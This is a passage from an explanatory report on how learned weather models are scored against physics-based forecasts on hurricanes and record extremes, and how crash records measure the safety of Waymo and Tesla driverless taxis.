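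Every new forecast also needs an "analysis", an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which weather services produce in much the same way as ERA5. Most learned models still start from these physics-based analyses, although the first models that work directly from observations are emerging (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*). If weather services shut down their physics-based systems to save money, most of their learned models would lose the analyses they start from.

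### Two ways to score a forecast

Developers first test a model on years kept out of its training data. They withhold whole years because weather maps from the same week are so alike that a model could do well on one by memorising another. A weather service can then run the model every day on current weather, before anyone knows the outcome.

The most common score is root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. For errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees, the squares average 6, so the RMSE is about 2.4 degrees. The largest error affects the score most because its square is 16, out of a total of 18.

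Because RMSE squares errors, it favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, even if that average never occurs. Suppose that when a certain weather pattern appears, a storm hits a port one day in four with winds of 20 metres per second, and on the other days the wind blows at 8. If nothing in the data indicates which will happen, the forecast with the lowest RMSE is the average, 11. The wind never blows at 11, and a forecaster who always predicts it will never issue a gale warning, which requires about 17.

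A probabilistic forecast avoids this by giving several possible outcomes, known as an ensemble. Meteorologists often score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two forecasts picked at random

For example, an ensemble might give four forecasts for the port: 8, 8, 8 and 20. Two forecasts picked at random, with the same one allowed twice, differ by 4.5 on average. The CRPS subtracts half of that, 2.25, from the forecasts' average error. If the storm misses, the average error is 3 and the score is 0.75. If it hits, the average error is 9 and the score is 6.75. Over many such days, with the storm hitting on a quarter of them, the score averages 2.25. A single forecast has no spread to subtract, so its CRPS is the size of its error.

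| Daily forecast for the port | RMSE | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Always 11 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Always 8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 on one day in four, chosen at random, and 8 on the rest | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| An ensemble of 8, 8, 8 and 20 | 5.2 (for its average) | 2.25 |

Lower is better for both scores. The ensemble and the constant forecast of 11 have the same RMSE, but the ensemble has half the CRPS. The forecaster in the third row predicts storms of the right strength and frequency but has the worst RMSE, because a storm predicted for the wrong day counts as an error twice, once on the day it was predicted and again on the day it occurs.

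A model trained on squared error therefore learns to blur its forecasts whenever the outcome is uncertain, so it underestimates the peak intensity of storms. Developers have begun to train models on the CRPS instead. ECMWF did this for its own ensemble, and according to its newsletter, Nvidia and Google DeepMind then adopted the approach.

### From trial runs to daily forecasts

ECMWF's learned model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, or AIFS. According to slides from GEWEX (2026), a climate-research programme, the developers tried many designs at a coarse resolution of about one degree, retrained the most promising at about 30 km, and then ran stricter tests to choose a final candidate. They trained the candidates on ERA5 and fine-tuned them on the analyses ECMWF uses in daily operations.

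*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF ran the system four times a day from October 2023 and published the forecasts, so the public could follow much of the trial. ECMWF made AIFS operational on 25 February 2025, after about 16 months and roughly 2,000 forecasts. Six months later it released version 1.1 to correct a problem with rain and snow forecasts. The trial did not prevent this fault from reaching the operational version, perhaps partly because most of the trial forecasts came from earlier versions.

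That first operational model gives a single forecast and was trained to minimise squared error, so it has the blurring problem. On 1 July 2025 ECMWF (2025) added an ensemble of 51 forecasts, which runs alongside the physics-based system. According to ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026), it upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026, after giving users test data for several months. ECMWF (2026) is still developing the physics-based model and plans to release the next version in the second quarter of 2027, after a six-month trial.

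The joint upgrade also showed how much the learned model, AIFS, depends on the physics-based one. The new physics-based system produced slightly different analyses, so engineers had to fine-tune AIFS to match. In ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, the new AIFS looks worse than the old one in places when each version starts from its own analysis and is scored against it. The new AIFS does better when both versions start from the new analysis and are scored against it. A change in the analysis used for scoring can therefore look like a change in forecast quality.

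The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three weather forecasting systems on 17 December 2025. NOAA's developers made the first, AIGFS, by fine-tuning Google DeepMind's GraphCast model. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes AIGFS as an emulator of NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS). ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that AIGFS uses up to 99.7% less computing than GFS and makes smaller errors when predicting cyclone tracks several days ahead.

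The other two are ensembles. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports early NOAA results in which the learned ensemble's forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than those of the physics-based one. In initial tests, a hybrid of the two did better than either alone. These are the agency's own figures, from before or around the launch, so they are weaker evidence than a full year of daily scores. But the hybrid's results give NOAA a good reason to keep running its physics-based ensemble, since the hybrid depends on it.

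### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Hurricanes are a harder test, and the forecasts are scored independently. After each season, the US National Hurricane Center reconstructs each storm's track and strength and compares the forecasts with this record. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 season, the first in which the centre's forecasters used AI models in real time. The table gives the average errors for the Atlantic. A forecast has skill only if it beats the baseline, a simple statistical forecast based on past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour.

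| Atlantic, 2025 | Position error after 1 / 3 / 5 days (nautical miles) | Wind-speed error after 1 / 3 / 5 days (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Official forecast, made by people | 31 / 81 / 169 | 9.3 / 14.6 / 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind (learned) | 26 / 67 / 173 | 9.4 / 14.6 / 21.9 |
| ECMWF (physics-based) | 38 / 103 / 175 | 14.8 / 29.6 / 35.3 |
| NOAA's GFS (physics-based) | 46 / 129 / 362 | 12.8 / 25.8 / 32.2 |
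| Simple baseline | 89 / 294 / 429 | 13.7 / 31.0 / 37.3 |

DeepMind's three-day position error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's and about half the GFS's. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day position error was 22% smaller than the official forecast's, but the official wind-speed forecasts there were better than DeepMind's at every range. The best five-day wind-speed forecasts there came from one of NOAA's specialised hurricane models, also physics-based, with an error of 12 knots against DeepMind's 16.7.

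One season is a small sample. The Atlantic comparison contains 103 three-day forecasts and only 59 five-day ones. Forecasters issue them every six hours, so many describe the same storm in nearly the same situation. DeepMind's model wasn't yet available for the first two Atlantic storms. The forecasters could also see its predictions before issuing their own, so the comparison doesn't fully separate their skill from the model's.

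*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, reported in September that DeepMind's model was ahead of the official track forecasts in both oceans for a second season. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre, and cover an unfinished season. The official report on 2025 came out in March 2026, so the 2026 report is probably months away.

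Learned models vary much more on wind speed. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AIFS predicted tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model in 2025 but had no skill on intensity. The physics-based model did no better on intensity, and its one-day wind error in the Atlantic was larger than that of the simple baseline. Global models of both kinds have trouble with the small, violent core of a hurricane.

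DeepMind's developers trained their model on records of tropical cyclones from the past 45 years as well as on global weather data, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reports that they also worked closely with scientists at the hurricane centre and Colorado State University. The cyclone records probably explain much of the difference from AIFS, because a storm's strongest winds cover too small an area for ERA5's grid cells to represent well.

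Storms that strengthen suddenly are still hard for everyone to forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues counted 23 episodes in the Atlantic in 2025 in which a storm's winds rose by at least 30 knots within a day, and errors in the official intensity forecasts were well above their five-year average. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts detected such episodes better than the models that forecasters had in real time. DeepMind's model ran in only the last of those seasons, so the comparison is little evidence of how well it performs.

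### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Forecasters were lucky in 2025 that the season's worst hurricanes resembled earlier ones. Sun and colleagues wanted to know how a learned model would handle a storm stronger than any it had seen. Nobody can collect examples of such storms, so they removed strong storms from the training data instead.

The researchers measured a tropical cyclone's strength by air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm intensifies. They made three training sets from the ERA5 maps for 1979 to 2015. The first left out every map in which pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. The second left out a quarter of the maps at random but kept the strong storms, to check whether having less data did any harm. The third kept every map. The researchers trained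 five copies of FourCastNet on each set and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that had reached about Category 5, with pressure below 970 hectopascals.

The copies trained on strong storms predicted the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Removing a random quarter of the training data made little difference. The copies trained without strong storms predicted some strengthening at first, but it slowed sharply near 988 hectopascals, the limit of their training data, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980. When started from a storm already stronger than that limit, these copies predicted that it would weaken.

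For Hurricane Lee in 2023, this would have meant forecasting a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming. The forecast contained no sign of the error. The usual scores didn't reveal it either, because all three versions did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong ones. A weather service that relied on average scores could have approved the blind version.

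More encouragingly, the researchers found that when they removed strong storms in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model could still predict some very strong storms there, apparently by using what it had learned from the other ocean. It did not learn from the deep winter storms of higher latitudes, which have equally low pressure and were always in the training data, but which draw their energy from a different source and have a different pattern of winds. So a model can apply what it learns in one region to another if the physics is similar enough.

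The study covers one type of weather and one fairly old model, which Sun and colleagues chose because they had enough computing power to train it 25 times. They expect other models to have the same weakness, since most are trained in a similar way, but they haven't tested this.

They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed physics. In a tropical cyclone, air pressure pushes air towards the centre, while the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation tend to carry it outwards. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, these effects should nearly cancel:

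g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

The left side of the equation is the inward push, which depends on gravity, g, and on how steeply the height Z of a surface of equal pressure rises with distance r from the storm's centre. On the right, V is the wind speed and f represents the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this equation, but the winds and pressures in FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre.

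The two failures were largely unrelated. The copies trained on all the data predicted strong storms much better than the blind copies, but their winds and pressures were no more consistent. A forecast can therefore be useful without obeying the equations, and making a model obey them might not help it predict storms unlike any in its training data. Checking physical consistency is still valuable to anyone who uses the whole wind field, for instance to estimate a storm surge, because a model could get the central pressure right but put the strongest winds in the wrong place.

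### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on record-breaking weather that had actually occurred. They searched the ERA5 data for 2020 for every time and place on land where temperature or wind broke the local record for that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate weather events, since one heatwave can break records in thousands of grid cells.

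They then compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all weather in 2020, most of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every forecast range, and its advantage was greatest in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records, and made heat records too cool and cold records too warm. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the old record loosely limited their forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

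Wessel and colleagues replied in October 2026 that much of this came from the comparison itself. Learned models that give a single forecast are often trained on squared error, as Zhang and colleagues also note, and this training leads them to predict averages, like the constant forecast of 11 at the port. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so its forecast can reach 20. If a meteorologist scores only the days when the storm hit, the forecast of 11 is always 9 too low, and someone who predicts 20 every day gets a perfect score. Scoring this way rewards people for predicting storms too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

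Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of this and also scored the cases in which the forecasts, rather than the observations, broke the record. In another test, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down to see how many real records it could predict for a given number of false alarms. If smoothing were the learned models' only fault, raising their forecasts should have removed much of the gap, but HRES still did better. The evidence on models that give a single forecast conflicts, however, because Wessel and colleagues cite two recent studies in which learned models contained more information about extremes than physics-based ones after statistical adjustment.

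It is clearer for ensembles. Wessel and colleagues tested two ensembles from Google DeepMind, an operational version of GenCast and its successor WeatherNext 2, on temperatures over land in 2022. They compared both with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, raw and after the kind of standard statistical correction that weather services apply before issuing forecasts. One of their measures was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

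| Heat records in 2022 | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics-based ensemble, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one predicted, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

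The raw physics-based ensemble predicted too few records, the corrected version predicted too many, and the learned ensembles were close to the right number. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in any of the 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier.

These results depend partly on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analyses, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Scored against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their lead, and for some forecast times the physics-based ensemble predicted records better. Scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, by 7% to 19% on the Brier score. But about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared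 with 62–63% for the physics-based one. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a reading from a single thermometer is compared with a forecast for a grid cell many kilometres wide.

The success with heat and the failure with cyclones are compatible. A temperature that breaks the record in London would be ordinary in Seville, and Sun's experiment suggests that a model can sometimes transfer what it learned in one region to another. But the model in that experiment had no examples from any region of storms as strong as the ones it failed to forecast. The operational models had also trained on more recent ECMWF analyses, so some events that broke the 1979–2017 records may have resembled weather in their training data. Wessel and colleagues tested only one variable in one year, and they say their results do not rule out problems with weather outside the training data.

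Newer evidence on cyclones is mostly favourable. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and the model behind WeatherNext 2 on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. However, even after fine-tuning on sharper analyses, their predicted storm strengths stayed close to those in ERA5, which underestimates the strength of many strong cyclones. The study also used real storms and didn't remove similar ones from the training data, so it doesn't answer Sun's question about the unprecedented storm.

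When Zhang's study came out, his co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology statement (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. That claim is now hard to defend on heat alone. The case is stronger for keeping physics-based models to supply starting conditions and to check learned models' forecasts of storms unlike any in their training data.

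### Why weather is the easiest of the four to check

A single day's forecast for the world's land can be compared with the weather in about 350,000 grid cells. Neighbouring cells have similar weather, so these amount to far fewer than 350,000 independent tests, but a few months of forecasts still provide a great deal of evidence about ordinary conditions. A weather service can also test each new version on years of past weather, whereas a driverless-car company largely has to start collecting evidence again after every update.

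Forecasts also don't affect the weather, whereas a car's movements affect how other drivers behave. A meteorologist can therefore test a new model on the weather of 2022, because that year's heatwave would have arrived whatever anyone predicted.

Outsiders can do much of this checking. Zhang's and Wessel's teams reached different conclusions, but both used forecasts from WeatherBench 2, a public archive, so other researchers can examine their work. Outsiders have no comparable archive of what driverless cars perceived and decided.

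Rare disasters are an exception because these advantages depend on having many cases. Five to seven tropical cyclones a year reach Category 5 worldwide. Under the 3/p rule, showing that a model misses fewer than one in ten of them takes about 30 such storms without a miss, or roughly five years of real-time forecasts, but AIFS went through three operational versions in under 15 months. Archived storms can supply some of the missing cases, but those in the training data aren't a fair test, and none can test how a model handles a storm stronger than any on record.

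Sun's method of withholding the strongest events from the training data is the best substitute so far, and weather services could require it before they rely on a new model. It would be expensive because developers would have to retrain the model from scratch, and it would test the retrained copy rather than the model in use. Developers could also add simulated extremes to the training data, as Sun's and Zhang's teams both suggest. The model would then depend on how realistic the simulations were, and nobody can check a simulated storm against observations if no such storm has ever happened.

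Running a learned model alongside a physics-based one helps most when they disagree, because the forecaster then knows to look more closely. It helps less when both are wrong in the same direction. About two in five heat records exceeded every forecast in the raw physics-based ensemble, so agreement between the two kinds of model on a moderate event doesn't prove that nothing worse is coming.

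## What crash records show about driverless cars

Serious crashes are rare, so evidence about driverless taxis builds up much more slowly than evidence about weather forecasts, and outsiders depend on the companies that run the taxis for most of it. Waymo's record is now long enough to support some firm conclusions, but no other company has published enough data for the same analysis.

### Where the data come from

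Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which a driver assistance or automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At first companies had to report even trivial damage. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

On 16 June 2025, NHTSA raised the property-damage threshold for reporting a driverless-car crash to $1,000 (Waymo, 2025). Companies must still report a crash below that amount if it involved only one vehicle, the driverless car struck something, an airbag deployed or someone alleged an injury. A company may therefore not have to report a van gently bumping its driverless car, though it would have to report the reverse. These rules help a regulator look for defects, but no record of human crashes is compiled this way, so Waymo has stopped comparing its minor crashes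 with those of human drivers.

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo reports its driverless mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies' cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for AI incidents in general. A rising count can mean that a system has become more dangerous, that people are using it more, or that they are reporting a larger share of incidents.

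Companies also write the crash reports themselves. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later imposed a consent order on Cruise for failing to report the crash fully. Insurance claims are a partial check on these reports, because people outside the company file them.

### How to build a human benchmark

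A human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Analysts start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, and they can understate the rate by counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles. According to figures that Waymo cites, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The fair comparison is 3.3, because a driverless-car company records every crash that involves one of its cars. Using 1.9 makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

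The human benchmark also has to reflect the roads the driverless cars use. Waymo's covers passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates, excluding freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare. It is then adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive within each county. Suppose people crash four times per million miles downtown and once per million in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6 crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should have a benchmark of 3.4. If it crashes twice per million miles, its crash rate is 25% above the benchmark before the adjustment and 41% below it afterward.

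Drivers don't report every crash to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the recorded rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

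The comparison still doesn't account for time of day, because the official mileage figures don't record it. People crash more often late at night, so if Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its benchmark predicts, a reduction of 94.8%. These figures imply that the benchmark predicts 58 such crashes and that three happened. The percentages for each city are consistent with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

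A count of three is small enough for luck to matter. At 95% confidence, the true average for that distance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Compared with 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The table applies the same calculation to Waymo's other two measures.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range that chance allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
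| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These ranges don't account for error in the benchmark, but the benchmark would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If the true expected number of serious crashes were 29 instead of 58, the reduction would still be 90%, with a range of 70% to 98% due to chance. The count of serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it gets the police report and marks it "unknown" until then. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

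The reductions vary a great deal by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Its software can do little to prevent another driver from hitting a stationary taxi from behind.

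### Deaths

Waymo's figures don't yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, so it includes them in "serious injury or worse" and doesn't list them separately. At most three of the crashes it has classified could have been fatal.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded IIHS, provides a rough benchmark. On non-freeway roads in and around Waymo's first four cities, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about six involvements. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, this would be good evidence of an improvement, because drivers with the human rate would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of avoiding fatal crashes over that distance. If all three were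 fatal, the evidence would be weak, because drivers with the human rate would have about a 15% chance of three or fewer. The benchmark includes many faster roads than Waymo's cars usually drive on, so the expected number could be well below six.

Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the cars could prevent deaths, but Waymo chose the simulator and ran the test itself.

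### Who did the counting

Waymo's own researchers developed the methods behind these figures and published them in peer-reviewed journals. The main paper, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. It reports 48 injuries, 18 airbag deployments and two suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The current results follow the same pattern over almost five times the distance. Peer reviewers can check the methods but don't usually investigate whether a company's records are complete.

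Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared insurance claims for driverless cars with those for human drivers. Their first study, also peer-reviewed, covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles and, according to Jang's paper on insurance pricing, found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92%. The bodily-injury estimate is based on only two claims, against about 25 expected, so its uncertainty range is wide, from 71% to 99%. Some claims also arrive long after a crash.

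These studies counted liability claims from other people, so they mostly measure crashes for which Waymo might have to pay. If other drivers cause most of Waymo's crashes, claims will fall by more than crashes do. The second study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 86% and 90% fewer claims, so better brakes and crash-avoidance features explain little of the difference.

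The IIHS study is the most independent comparison of crash rates. Teoh and colleagues began with 977 separate incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, happened under manual control or involved no real crash, and two with unusable descriptions. They read the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each answer, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes, which biases the comparison against the driverless cars.

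Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the human rate. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between 60% and 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, but the underlying counts differ. Waymo compares 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human benchmark of 3.77, while Teoh and colleagues compare 0.28 with 1.49. Waymo counts more minor injuries among its own crashes and adds unreported crashes to the human total. The similar results are reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses, though they cover different periods.

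The IIHS researchers still relied on Waymo for mileage, and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote and partly redacted. Two of the three researchers had earlier helped write guidelines, alongside Waymo employees, for such studies. No journal has published the paper yet.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes driverless cars and people have, rather than the number, so it doesn't need mileage data and can include every company that files reports. The study used a language model to classify the written descriptions and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 19% to 56% as large for driverless cars as for people, depending on the definitions. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large. In the more serious rear-end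 crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as another vehicle hit it from behind.

This method can't show that driverless cars crash less, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would get the same result as one with half as many. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, so including every company doesn't add much variety.

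Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, which read only the company's descriptions, classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in seven of them. Human readers may do better, but this is a reason for caution about any judgement of fault based on a company's own account, including the IIHS finding that the automated car was probably the main contributor in only 14% of police-reportable crashes. Injury and airbag totals depend much less on how the company describes the crash.

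### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it may not be much of an achievement. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in a headline. Teoh and colleagues agree that a service isn't necessarily safe just because it has a lower crash rate than people do, but they consider the average driver a legitimate baseline because it reflects how people actually drive. Waymo says it can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's record, such drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average.

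The choice of area matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. Removing Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes lowers its benchmark to about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts its cars use, while IIHS includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with about 76% from the IIHS figures. For all police-reportable crashes there, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. All three estimates show a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

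Injury rates are also lower because there is no driver to injure, and many of these cars carry no passengers either. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved empty Waymo cars. Among the more serious driverless crashes, Jang found injuries in 28% overall and in 44% of those with someone aboard. If the same ratio applied to Waymo's injury total, having someone aboard every car would reduce its advantage from 82% to roughly 72%. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that they deploy 95% less often than those in human-driven cars. Putting fewer people at risk is also a benefit of driverless cars, though it doesn't show how well they drive.

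#### New cities, freeways and snow

Waymo reports no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, which it presents as 100% fewer than human drivers. This is strong evidence in Los Angeles, where the human benchmark predicts about ten over the same distance. In Austin it predicts between three and four, and average human drivers would have about a 3% chance of having none. In Atlanta it predicts about two, and that chance is 15%. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo calling Atlanta "a clear illustration" of its safety when its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there. For that distance the benchmark predicted 1.2 serious crashes, and average human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. Waymo's lower rates of injuries and airbag deployments in Atlanta are much better evidence.

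Waymo's taxis served 14 cities by September, but most of these cities have no published comparison yet. The five areas that do get no appreciable snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where 22% of the police-reported crashes IIHS found among human drivers happened. Crashes at freeway speeds do more harm, and a car that develops a fault there can't always stop safely in its lane. A good record on city streets is a reason to expect good results on freeways, but it doesn't measure how safely the cars drive there.

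#### Software that changes during the count

Waymo combines results from every version of its software, so a good average could hide a bad version. If one version had driven 32 million miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, it would have added about 21 crashes to the total of 183 and lowered the overall reduction only from 82% to 80%. Waymo says it combines versions because smaller samples have less statistical power. That is true, but the combined public figures can't be used to confirm that any particular release was safe.

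The crash records suggest that the cars have not become worse overall. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer after 220 million. A total of three serious crashes at each distance would produce these percentages, as well as the 95% after 271 million. If the total stayed at three, the cars drove the latest 100 million miles without a serious crash, while human drivers would have had more than 20 over the same distance. Late police reports could still change this count.

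#### Danger without a crash

Hawkins, The Verge's transportation editor, reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. A car that passes a stopped school bus, enters a closed lane or blocks an ambulance adds no crash to the record if it hits nothing, even if the patient in the ambulance dies. Waymo also counts a crash only if something touches its car, the same rule used in police records for human drivers. If a Waymo taxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison with human drivers leaves that crash out.

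Most dangerous driving should eventually lead to a crash, so an injury rate this low is good evidence that the fleet does not often drive dangerously. Crash totals are much weaker evidence about mistakes that rarely cause harm but sometimes kill, such as passing a stopped school bus, because 271 million miles may be too few to reveal them.

### Companies that publish less

Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025, with employees aboard to monitor the cars. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* counted 14 reported crashes by early 2026, two with minor injuries. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs compared the first nine crashes with an estimated 500,000 miles driven. That is about one crash every 55,000 miles, while human drivers have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles.

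This comparison is unfair to Tesla. The human figure appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles, and correcting this lowers it from 500,000 miles to about 300,000. Tesla's total also includes crashes that most people would never report to the police. IIHS judged 22% of earlier federal reports serious enough to be police-reportable. If the same share applied here, Tesla would have had about two such crashes, or one every 250,000 miles, close to the human rate in Austin. But that share is probably too low for reports filed under the newer rules, and the monitors may have prevented other crashes. With so few crashes, Tesla's true rate could be several times better or worse than that of human drivers.

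For months Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of crashes as confidential business information. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* covered their release in May 2026. The descriptions showed that a remote employee had been driving in two of the crashes. In one, the car went up a kerb and into a metal fence, and in the other it hit a construction barrier at about 9 mph. Readers of the earlier, redacted reports could not have known that these were human errors.

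Tesla has since launched the Cybercab, a purpose-built driverless taxi. Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of them happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with injuries happened at higher speeds, during trials with a test driver. The total of eight is therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars drive themselves, and nobody can calculate a crash rate from it without the mileage for each kind of driving.

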